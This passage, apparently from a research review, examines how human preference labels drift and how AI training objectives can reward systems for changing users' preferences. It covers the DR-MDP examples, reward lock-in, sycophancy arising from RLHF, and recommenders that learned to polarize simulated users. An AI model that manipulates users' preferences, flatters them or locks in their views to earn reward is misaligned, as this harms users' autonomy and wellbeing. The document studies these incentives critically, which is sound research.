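The PluriHarms figure is hard to interpret because nobody scored the same request twice. All 673 cases come from seven pairs of similar requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the pairs differ in ways that should affect the score. In one of these, the first request asks how a school records and shares students' grades and the second asks what personal details it keeps, so a person who scores the second one higher is not being inconsistent.

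In each of the other three pairs, the two requests have the same meaning but different wording. In 17% of those cases, a person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a request with the same purpose but different technical language. The average scores for these two wordings also differed, at 80 and 65, so adding more raters would not have removed the effect. However, a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and a reader could reasonably find the first wording more alarming.

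In PRISM, the researchers could apply a stricter test. They found 44 cases in which a person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same chatbot to the same prompt, and they sorted these cases by hand into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
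| Measurement artifact (the person seems to have misread the answer or the task) | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply that agreed with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% figure applies only to the 44 cases, which Ghafouri and colleagues selected because they were inconsistent. They acknowledge that such a sample can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They also had no direct evidence of what the raters were thinking. They classified all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes based on whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such exchanges.

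Even the "Hello" case may have another explanation. PRISM participants scored up to four opening answers side by side. A participant might score the same greeting 100 next to three clumsy ones and 10 next to three better ones. That participant would have a real preference and would be using the scale to compare the answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here. They grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied within random sets of requests. Someone who scores one privacy request 10 and another 90 looks inconsistent by this measure, even if the second request is much worse.

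To see how much rater inconsistency matters, they simulated panels of five raters. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of the raters reached a different majority verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 requests (11%). Panels drawn from the less consistent half differed on 11 requests (7%). The published 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two results, so the effect of removing inconsistent raters is probably closer to 11%. Verdicts also flip more easily on borderline requests, which make up most of PluriHarms.

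Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency is more than random noise, which developers already handle by collecting more ratings or estimating how reliable each rater is. Random noise should push scores up as often as down, but the less consistent raters scored requests 13 points lower on average. They add that a single noise model can't replace their four types, because developers should treat each type differently. For a measurement artifact, for instance, they should repair the question or screen the raters. The paper also argues against inattention as the explanation, since the conflicts persisted among people who passed attention checks. Raters' demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer could not use them to screen people out in advance.

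The paper's argument about lower scores is weaker than it first appears because of how it measured inconsistency. Someone who gives a high score to anything that mentions self-harm will look consistent and severe, while someone who considers what each request actually asks for will look less consistent and may well be more lenient. The reactor example supports the paper's case better, since the wording changed the average there. The paper leaves open whether filtering or reweighting the ratings would produce a better reward model.

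### Fifteen months of votes on unchanged models

These studies lasted days or used data from a single round of collection, so they would not show a slow shift in standards. Chatbot Arena, a public website, ran long enough to detect one. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous AI models, and then votes for one, a tie, or "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only votes in which both models were frozen, meaning the developer had published that exact version as fixed.

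For the same pair of frozen models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in mid-2023 and at least 50 in 2024. The share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a simple threshold model. The voter perceives the quality of the two answers as q_a and q_b, and the lowest quality she will accept is r.

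- If max(q_a, q_b) < r, she votes that both are bad.
- Otherwise she votes for the answer with the higher quality.

Suppose she considers the first answer a 6 out of 10 and the second a 4. With a threshold of 5, she votes for the first. If her threshold rises to 7, she rejects both. Her absolute judgment of whether the first answer is good enough has changed, but her relative judgment that it is better than the second has not.

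Voters might choose "both are bad" more often because they have a higher threshold, or because they examine the answers more closely and notice more flaws. Chen and colleagues count both as pickiness, and the votes don't distinguish between them. The cause might also lie outside the voters, for example in harder prompts. After the researchers adjusted for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the conversations, the rise was still 1.57 points a month, and on easy English prompts with no follow-up it was 1.30. They had labels describing the prompts but not the text, so they might have missed some change in what people asked.

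Changes in the crowd as the site grew do not explain the rise either. Among 24,508 voters observed over at least a month, individuals became harsher by 1.90 points a month. (The researchers identified voters by internet address, which several people can share.) Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived, so they seem to have picked up higher standards before using the site. Voters were not harsher in the vote right after seeing a strong model, so a brief contrast effect is unlikely to be the cause.

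Relative judgments were more stable in 2024. When voters chose a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, and this share showed no trend over seven months, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way. Over the same period, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by roughly 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points in the early months, when few people were voting on a small set of models, and from December it stayed about 5 points below where it began. The evidence for stable relative judgments therefore comes from only seven months, though those months contain 92% of the votes.

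This stability is in the overall split among voters. Individual voters may well have switched answers from one day to the next, as people did in the three-day retest, and the split would stay the same if the switches canceled out. Measurement error without drift would produce the same result.

Chen and colleagues think that people judge an AI model against all the AI they have experienced, so each better model raises the standard for the rest. They estimate that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would score 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet the share of all votes that were "both are bad" hardly changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%. If their explanation is right, AI systems changed what people find acceptable, a large-scale induced preference change that nobody intended. But model quality rose almost in a straight line over the period, so its effect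 can't be separated from that of anything else that grew steadily. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which some people use stronger AI and others weaker AI before everyone rates the same saved answers.

### Using frozen models to measure the drift

The frozen models all seemed to get worse together, so Chen and colleagues could use some of them to correct the verdicts on the others. For each of 18 models with many votes, they estimated the month-by-month rise in "both are bad" verdicts using only pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted this rise from the verdicts on the model's own pairs.

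Suppose the share for one model's pairs rises from 15% in January to 21% in April, while the share for the other frozen pairs rises by 5 points. The correction subtracts those 5 points, leaving a 1-point rise that might be related to the model itself. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, with an average rise of 1.40 points a month. Afterward, the average was 0.19 points, and only three models still showed a significant rise.

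A developer could do much the same by mixing a fixed set of old items into every month's labeling work. If raters begin to judge the old items more harshly, their standards have changed, and the developer can adjust the new items' scores for that change. Saved answers to saved prompts would be a better reference than frozen models, because frozen models still answer whatever people ask that month.

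Developers may not want to remove all the drift. If people now need more from an assistant than they did in 2023, their harsher judgment is accurate. Chen and colleagues suggest that evaluation platforms report both the raw and corrected figures.

### People's own statements two years later

Before they scored any answers, the PRISM participants wrote two to five sentences about how they wanted AI systems to behave. In September 2025, nearly two years later, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of them, from 52 countries. In that time, the share of these participants who used language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19% to 2%.

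Kirk and colleagues showed each person their 2023 statement and asked whether it still reflected their preferences. Among those who replied, 92% agreed or strongly agreed that it did, but 47% edited it when given the chance. Kirk and colleagues describe the edits as small, with an average of 121 characters inserted, deleted or replaced. That is about one sentence in a statement of only a few sentences. Only one topic, a wish for personalized guidance, became significantly more common in the new versions, rising from 42% to 50% of participants.

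The 92% probably overstates how stable these preferences are. People tend to agree with statements that a survey shows them, and many don't like to contradict themselves. Rereading their own words may also have reminded them of reasons they had forgotten. And general statements are easy to endorse, so someone who wrote in 2023 that AI should be honest and polite is unlikely to reject that later, even if their taste in answers has changed.

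A stricter version of this study would have people write a new statement before they see the old one. It would also show some participants a stranger's statement. If 80% said it reflected their preferences, the 92% figure for people's own statements would be much less impressive.

The same study offers some evidence about behavior. Kirk and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama model on the 2023 ratings, one on everyone's pooled ratings and one that also learned from each person's own ratings. Without knowing which was which, the returning participants compared these two with the original model and a version that had only written information about the user. They chose the individually trained version's opening answer as best 32% of the time, the pooled version's 29%, the original model's 22% and the written-information version's 18%.

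Ratings from 2023 were therefore still useful in 2025. Most of the benefit came from the pooled ratings, and individual ratings added little. The trained models also wrote longer answers, which people favored. Adjusting for length reduced the advantage of both trained versions, although the individually trained one kept a significant lead over the original. Some of the preference that lasted for two years may be a preference for longer answers.

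Training on the ratings also changed the models' manner. An automated grader, scoring conversations from 1 to 10, rated the trained models 0.50 points higher on sycophancy and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking, which means behaving like a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences. People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after adjusting for length, though they rewarded specific and concrete answers more. Sycophancy also tended to build within a conversation. When either the model or the user flattered more in one turn, the other was slightly more likely to do so in the next. Kirk and colleagues worry about how this affects people over months or years, but they did not measure it.

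### Which labels go out of date

The labels that seem to go out of date fastest are those that record whether an answer is good enough, such as thumbs up or down, pass or fail verdicts, and scores out of five. On Chatbot Arena, the chance of an outright rejection rose at a rate of about 20 percentage points a year. This matters when a developer turns scores into comparisons. If one answer received a 4 in January and another received a 3 in August, the August answer may well be the better one. It is safer to pair scores that the same person gave at about the same time. Harmfulness scores are also absolute judgments and might drift in a similar way, but PluriHarms collected only one round of them, so it can't show the direction of any drift.

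Direct comparisons appear to last longer. Their main weakness is that one person's single choice is unreliable from the start, and a developer can reduce this problem more by repeating comparisons than by replacing old ones with new ones. However, the evidence that comparisons last comes from crowds. None of these studies had the same people compare the same two chatbot answers a year apart. A model that adapts to one user depends on that user's choices, which the crowd's average may hide.

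Some people's judgments about difficult moral trade-offs are more stable than others'. In the kidney study, some participants gave the patients' features much the same weights throughout, while for others a model's predictions were already becoming less accurate within days. A developer who wants to represent people's views should probably ask everyone at least twice to find out whose judgments are stable.

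People may still endorse general statements about how AI should behave two years later, partly because the statements are vague enough to fit even after more specific tastes change. Some labels were never informative. If a person has no view about a reply to "Hello", asking again next year won't produce a better label. Some researchers propose giving more weight to recent answers to correct for drift, but in this case that would only replace an old random score with a new one.

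## Formal models of an AI that can change the preferences it is judged by

Voters on Chatbot Arena may have become harder to please because AI systems got better, an effect that nobody intended and that didn't benefit the systems. But a system trained to please people could benefit from changing their preferences, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Formal models can show when a training objective rewards this, but not how often real systems do it.

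### Adding the person to the model

Researchers usually describe an AI system that makes a series of decisions as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts:

- a set S of states the world can be in
- a set A of actions the system can take
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives each step a score

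A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps.

Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), in which the person can change too. They add a set Θ of cognitive states the person could be in. The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action that moves the world from s to s′ can also move the person from θ to θ′. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′).

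Each of these reward functions scores every possible step, including those at which the person would be in a different state. This is realistic, since a sober man can have a firm view about whether his friends should let him drive when he is drunk.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist (the "influenced" state). If it does nothing, he returns to or stays in his natural state. His scores for one step are:

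| | The AI does nothing | The AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because natural Bob and influenced Bob prefer different policies. Over three steps, natural Bob gives a total reward of 30 to doing nothing and −300 to showing him conspiracy theories every time, while influenced Bob gives −300 to doing nothing and +300 to showing him the conspiracy theories.

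The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states, θ_0, θ_1 and so on, under the inaction policy. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an influence incentive if and only if every policy that is optimal under that objective influences the person.

Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, an objective can create an influence incentive even if the system isn't trying to change people. In their example, an objective rewards only random behavior. If that behavior happens to change people, the objective creates an influence incentive, even though changing people adds nothing to the score. Some earlier definitions exclude such side effects, but Carroll and colleagues include them because the person ends up changed either way.

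The definition also counts any departure from the natural evolution as influence, however small or welcome. Almost any useful assistant influences its users by this standard, so the kind of influence an objective rewards matters much more than whether it rewards any.

### How satisfying Bob changes him

Suppose the system maximizes Bob's satisfaction at each moment, as he judges it at that moment. This is the real-time reward objective:

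maximize the expected value of Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

where the sum runs over the steps from t = 0 to H − 1, and θt is Bob's cognitive state at step t. Bob starts in his natural state, so he scores the first conspiracy theory at −100. By the second step he is a conspiracy theorist and gives it +100.

| Horizon | Total if the AI influences Bob at every step | Total if the AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
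| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 4 steps | 200 | 40 |

From three steps onward, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way.

One could defend this result on the grounds that, if the scores are right, Bob gets more satisfaction in total, and if natural Bob minded enough to outweigh that, he should have given a score below −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that natural Bob would then have to adjust his score to the horizon. Over ten steps, influence earns 800 and inaction earns 100, so natural Bob could block influence only by scoring the first conspiracy theory below −800. Influenced Bob could then raise his own scores and natural Bob could lower his again, without end.

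The total also makes sense only if natural Bob's points and influenced Bob's points are worth the same. Another of the paper's examples shows what can go wrong with this assumption. A person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in one cognitive state, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in the other. They prefer inaction by 5 points in both states. But over two steps starting in the first state, inaction earns 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing the person once and then stopping earns 0 + 25 = 25. A system that maximizes the total therefore influences the person, which they don't want in either state, because this moves them into a state in which they score everything higher.

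A developer who collects star ratings can't easily tell whether a user has become happier or just rates more generously. If the scores did measure happiness, a defender of real-time reward could say that the second state is better to be in.

### When influence pays off in the end

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a class of simple models that are finite and deterministic. The person has two possible cognitive states, θ_A and θ_B, and starts in θ_A. In a situation the system can reach, a particular action moves the person permanently to θ_B.

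Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average real-time reward per step, over an unlimited future, when the system follows policy π starting from world state s and cognitive state θ. Let s_0 be the starting state of the world and s′ its state just after the influence. Theorem 1 says that if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ_B) − max r̄(π_A, s_0, θ_A) > ε

for a positive number ε, where the maximum covers every policy π_A that never influences the person, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

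In words, if the changed person can be more satisfied on average than the unchanged person ever could be, a system that looks far enough ahead will change them. The cost of bringing about the change is limited, while the benefit keeps accumulating. In Bob's case, the first step earns −100 instead of +10, a loss of 110. Each later step earns 100 instead of 10, a gain of 90, so two later steps more than make up for the first. (Bob can change back, which puts him outside the theorem, but the arithmetic works the same way.)

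The theorem doesn't imply that the change is bad, since a tutor who gets a bored student to enjoy math could satisfy its condition. It also doesn't specify how far ahead the system has to look. If influence loses 100 points at first and then gains a hundredth of a point per step, the system needs a horizon of more than 10,000 steps for influence to produce a net gain.

### Judging by the preferences a person started with

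One remedy is to score every step by the preferences the user had at the start, using R_θ0 throughout. The system then shouldn't gain anything by making the user easier to please, because the user's later preferences don't count. This initial reward objective works well if Bob starts in his natural state, where doing nothing for three steps earns 30 and constant influence earns −300.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the best policy by those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, even though he would return to his natural state if left alone. If he returned to it by chance and asked the system to stop, the best policy would still be to influence him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term other writers use for the entrenchment of a whole society's values. Retraining on fresh data might not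 end the lock-in, because Bob, while influenced, would ask for more conspiracy theories.

They also describe a more ordinary case, a therapy chatbot trained on a client's current preferences. If the client endorses unhealthy ways of thinking when the developer records those preferences, the chatbot may keep encouraging that thinking, even if he would have come to question it on his own.

Another of their examples uses a cooking video game, in which a person and a robot make soup together and people come to like whichever job they do. Suppose the player cares about the score and likes delivering finished soups, but has no interest in handling onions. If she puts a single onion in a pot, she'll start to enjoy that job too. She initially values onions only for what they add to the score, so a robot that serves her initial preferences has reason to stop her from ever picking one up. It would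 do this even when using the onion would raise the team's score, and she might never find out that she would enjoy the other job.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) gives a related result for a population. In its model, the more strongly an AI system sticks to people's historical preferences, the worse off the population is. Such a system gives no weight to its users' future selves. Quickly updating the system's model of users' values may offset some of the harm and partly prevent lock-in. That seems right when people change for their own reasons, but quick updating would do little for influenced Bob.

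### The reluctant poet

More surprisingly, judging an AI only by a person's initial preferences can also lead it to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

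Ambitious Derek's reward function favors a life in poetry, so the best policy by his initial preferences is to encourage him at every step. He becomes a poet, and his cognitive state changes to one in which he dislikes it. From then on, his current preferences score each step at −10. After a hundred such steps his real-time total is −1,000, while the assistant is still doing what the objective rewards. The best policy would be the same if unhappy Derek scored each step at −1,000, because the objective uses only his initial preferences.

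The assistant doesn't gain from the change in Derek's preferences itself. The change is a side effect of giving him what he first wanted, so a system may change a person's preferences even if the later ones are hidden from it.

Carroll and colleagues label this outcome undesirable but accept that readers may disagree. Derek did say he wanted to be a poet even if it meant giving up his happiness, and some people think a hard life spent on something worthwhile is better than a pleasant one. A developer who shares that view may not mind this outcome, though the lock-in problem would remain.

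### Eight ways to choose whose judgment counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, r(θ, t) is the score for step t under cognitive state θ, and Σ adds up the scores over the steps. The totals are expected values wherever chance is involved.

| Objective | What the system maximizes | Intuition | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r(θ_t, t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist if the horizon is three steps or more |
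| Final | Σ r(θ_H, t) | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores every earlier objection, so it rewards influencing Bob even at a horizon of one step |
| Initial | Σ r(θ_0, t) | A system can't gain by changing preferences if only the original ones count | Locks in influenced Bob and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts | Σ r(θ, t), with each θ weighted by its probability at step t under inaction | The person should judge as they would have developed without the AI | Still makes Derek a poet, and gives up on helping people improve on their natural course |
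| Constrained real-time | Σ r(θ_t, t), using only policies that keep the natural reward evolution | Influence is safe to ignore once the system can't exert any | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic | r(θ_t, t), one step at a time | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | Σ r(θ*, t) for one chosen state θ* | One set of preferences is the correct one | Someone has to choose θ*, and serving it can still move the person away from it |
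| ParetoUD | No single total. The policy must do at least as well as inaction by every θ, and no other such policy may be better by one θ without being worse by another | Help should be welcome to every version of the person | Often allows only inaction |

The final reward objective gives the system the most freedom to influence people. If the system influences Bob for a single step, he judges that step afterward as a conspiracy theorist and scores it at +100. If it does nothing, he scores the step at +10. In Derek's case, the best policy is to encourage him at every step except the last, presumably so that he reverts to admiring the poet's life just before he judges.

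"UD" in ParetoUD stands for unambiguous desirability. It builds on a test for nudges from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, which asks whether people approve of a nudge both before and after it. Write EU_θ(π) for the total that cognitive state θ expects from policy π. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

Unlike real-time reward, this test never adds one cognitive state's points to another's. It also allows some influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, but every version of Taylor thinks that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the AI to encourage either career and doesn't favor one over the other.

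Only inaction passes ParetoUD in Bob's case, because natural Bob gives his highest possible total to a system that does nothing and would score any other policy lower. A policy also fails the test if Bob would object to it in any cognitive state that some policy could produce, even if the system never produces that state. Suppose the AI could teach Bob to check his sources, and natural Bob would welcome this. ParetoUD would still rule it out if influenced Bob, the conspiracy theorist, would hate it, even though influenced Bob might never exist.

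Carroll and colleagues doubt that a developer could use a single objective everywhere. Their best argument is a second story with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energized, she scores nudges at +100 and inaction at −100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would say the AI should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. No formula that uses only the scores and transitions can give both answers, because those are identical in the two stories.

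Carroll and colleagues accept that a complete description might separate the two cases, for example by including the facts that conspiracy theories tend to be false and exercise tends to be healthy. But they doubt that developers could collect everything relevant, especially for a general assistant that people use for thousands of things.

### Which training methods fit which objective

Carroll and colleagues match six of the eight objectives to existing work. The other two, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, are their own proposals.

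Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning resemble real-time reward, because their reward is usually a click or other engagement from the user as they are at that moment. Most recommenders in use when Carroll and colleagues wrote were closest to myopic reward, since they picked each item for its immediate result. Natural shifts reward resembles earlier research on simulated recommenders. A developer who first learned what a user wants and then trained a chatbot on long simulated conversations would be using something like initial reward. Privileged reward resembles methods that try to find out what people truly want by removing cognitive biases from their feedback.

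RLHF resembles different objectives depending on what counts as a step. If each token (a word or part of a word) is a step, it resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading all of it and their views may have changed as they read. If each complete answer is a step, it resembles myopic reward.

Carroll and colleagues say that these matches rely on simplifications, and they make three main assumptions:

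- The information available to the system reveals the person's cognitive state.
- People in the same cognitive state change in the same way.
- Training covers all the situations and cognitive states the system will meet in use.

The first assumption is doubtful for paid raters, since the conversations they judge may reveal nothing about them. Matching RLHF to final reward also requires assuming that each rater returns to the same starting state before reading the next answer. Any resulting incentive is to influence the rater rather than the eventual user.

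Without these assumptions, a reward model mixes the judgments of many people in many cognitive states. Carroll and colleagues regard this mixture as a privileged reward that nobody deliberately chose, and they see no reason to expect it to balance those judgments well.

They suggest that final reward could explain why RLHF produces sycophancy, since flattery and an air of authority can persuade a rater to prefer an answer. But sycophancy doesn't require anyone's preferences to change, because ordinary training on raters' choices would also produce it if they already liked agreeable answers.

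### What a longer horizon does

Researchers have disagreed about whether a system that looks further ahead is more likely to influence people. Some recommended short horizons as a safeguard, while others gave examples of influence at a horizon of one step. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by identifying three separate effects of a longer horizon.

First, a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes ten steps, a system trained on five-step episodes can't do it during training and so can't learn that it increases reward. Second, a longer horizon gives the system more time to recover any reward it loses by influencing someone, as with Bob. Third, it can include drawbacks that appear too late to count under a short horizon.

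Clickbait, their example of the third effect, gets an immediate click but makes the user trust the next recommendation less. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a trusting user gives a news story 5 and clickbait 8, but gives 1 to whatever comes right after clickbait. Over a horizon of one step, clickbait scores higher, 8 to 5. Over two steps, starting with clickbait scores at most 8 + 1 = 9, while two news stories score 10.

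The best two-step plan is a news story followed by clickbait, for a total of 13, because the plan ends before the loss of trust reduces the total. A system that makes a new two-step plan after every recommendation never reaches the second step of any plan, so it keeps choosing news. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

All three effects appear in another of their examples. The system can do nothing and earn 1 point per step, or follow a plan that changes the person. The plan earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on. This might describe a game that is frustrating to learn, then thrilling, then gradually boring.

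| Horizon | Total from the plan | Total from doing nothing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −20 | 2 | Do nothing |
| 5 steps | 4 | 5 | Do nothing |
| 6 steps | 10 | 6 | Influence |
| 15 steps | 19 | 15 | Influence |
| 16 steps | 15 | 16 | Do nothing |

At a horizon of one step, the system can't change the person, because the change takes two steps. Influencing the person is the optimal policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who shortened the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution against influence would create an incentive for it.

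Real systems can influence people in many ways, and each may be rewarded over different horizons. A longer horizon that removes the incentive for clickbait might also allow a recommender to learn to build a habit in its users. Carroll and colleagues present this case as hypothetical and note that researchers don't yet know whether real recommenders learn such harmful long-term strategies.

It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how it would affect the user's watch time over the whole session. The system chose one video at a time, but the watch time it predicted also depended on later choices. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company keeps retraining such a system on the results of its recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will approach the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would produce.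 They add that accurate predictions are hard to get and that users and content keep changing, so real systems may fall well short of that policy.

### Objections to the model

An ordinary MDP could replace the DR-MDP mathematically by including the person's cognitive state in the state of the world, but someone would still have to choose the objective. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary MDP can express an objective, once chosen, if the state records everything that has happened so far. The most obvious choice is to score each step by the person's current cognitive state. This is real-time reward, the objective that leads the AI to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

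The need for a do-nothing baseline is harder to dismiss. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count serving news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. Social media researchers have compared platforms' algorithms with reverse-chronological feeds, random recommendations and no platform at all. A recommender might influence people relative to one of these baselines but not another. ParetoUD also depends heavily on the baseline, because almost any policy could look like an improvement on a bad enough one.

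Carroll and colleagues reply that the definitions are still useful for theory, and that developers have more reason to be careful about influence when nobody can say what inaction would mean. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't tell a developer how much influence an existing product has.

The model also assumes that the system's designers know all of a person's possible reward functions and how each action changes them. In practice, they would have to learn these from data. Carroll and colleagues say this strengthens their conclusion, because the problem of whose judgment should count remains even with perfect knowledge. They are right about the choice between objectives, but the assumption matters more for predicting what real systems will do, since a system in training has to discover a way to influence people before training can reward it. If effective influence is rare or hard to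 find, an incentive that exists in the model could have little effect in practice.

Most of the examples are small and invented, with scores that Carroll and colleagues chose. They defend the scores as plausible answers from people in those states of mind, and they point out that one example is enough to show that an objective can fail. But a handful of examples can't show how common such failures are. Carroll and colleagues call for further work with real human data.

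Perhaps the model's most serious limitation is that it cannot directly express a preference about being changed. The reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) scores the action and its effect on the world, but not the person's move from θ to θ′. Bob can therefore object to seeing conspiracy theories, but he can't separately object to becoming a conspiracy theorist. Similarly, a woman might be glad to lose her religious faith through argument but horrified to lose it through loneliness. The model captures this preference only if it happens to show up in her scores for particular actions. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest letting reward functions score changes between cognitive states.

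Kanwal and Tran (2026) take up this idea in *Constructive Alignment*, where they treat alignment as the problem of governing how AI systems shape people's preferences over time. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. This division could help with a case like Diana's, where a passing wish to stay on the couch conflicts with a longer-term goal.

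They also want an objective to include people's preferences about being changed. One of their conditions limits how far a system may shift someone's preferences in a single step and in total. The single-step limit would rule out a sudden conversion, and the total limit would stop a system from reaching the same result slowly. To set either limit, a developer would need to measure how far a preference has moved. A limit on size alone would also treat a large change that someone sought from a therapist the same as an equally large one they never asked for.

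## Simulations and training experiments: do systems learn to change their users?

A training objective can reward a system for changing people without the system ever learning to do so. Since 2020, several research groups have trained systems under such objectives to see what the systems learn. Training on real people would be expensive, and unethical where the influence might hurt them, so nearly all of these experiments use simulated users. The researchers had to choose how the simulated users' preferences would change, if at all, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

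### Influence from training that looks one step ahead

A news recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate either by learning more about its readers or by making them easier to predict, for instance by narrowing their interests or driving away readers with unusual tastes. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the second route auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change that a system's own behavior causes in the data it receives.

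A system trained only on immediate results might not learn to change its users, since the benefit arrives later. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden when it exists but the system behaves as if it didn't. They tested how well it stays hidden with a small game in which a system plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating on the current move, but cooperating raises the next reward by a full point. Cooperating represents giving up some reward now to change users and earn more later, so a system that maximizes only the current reward should defect.

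With ordinary training, the systems nearly always defected. Many learned to cooperate when the researchers added population-based training, in which many copies of a system train side by side and copies of the best 20% regularly replace the worst 20%. Each copy still trained only on its immediate reward, but the selection favored copies that had cooperated earlier and were now collecting the benefit. Q-learning, a common method that estimates how much reward each action brings, also led to persistent cooperation in three of five runs, without selection. A system that mostly repeats its moves usually cooperates just after it has already cooperated, so it overestimates the reward from cooperating.

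Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. In their simulation, seeing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who weren't interested in the top article became less likely to return. Readers changed under any recommender, so the experiment tested whether selection would make them change more. With selection, accuracy rose faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with selection caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it.

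As a remedy, the researchers moved each copy between separate groups of users, so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier influence. This mostly worked in the small game but failed in the recommender. So a developer can't make a system short-sighted just by rewarding one reply at a time. For example, a company that tests several versions of a chatbot for a month and keeps the one with the most returning users is selecting for results over a month, however it trained each version.

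### A recommender that learned to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender that did look ahead. It showed each simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point for every click. Each user was defined by their chances of clicking on an article from each kind of source. The "strong left" user, for example, started at 40% for left-wing articles and 10% for each of the others.

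Whenever a left-wing user saw a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles went up by a random factor, to a maximum of 75%. Right-wing users reacted to left-wing articles in the same way. This simplifies a research finding that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarized.

Suppose the factor is always 1.1 (a made-up value). Seven right-wing articles then take the strong left user from 40% to the maximum. Those seven articles produce only 0.7 expected clicks, but 23 left-wing articles afterward produce 17.25, about 18 in total. Showing left-wing articles from the start would produce 12.

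The trained recommender learned this strategy. It used roughly the first quarter of the articles to identify which side a user was on, mostly showed the opposing side in the second quarter, and then mostly showed the user's own side. It did not use the strategy on centrists, because the rule gave it no way to polarize them. It did use it on users who had not appeared in training.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations don't affect later preferences. Their definition excludes side effects, which the DR-MDP paper includes in its definition of an influence incentive.

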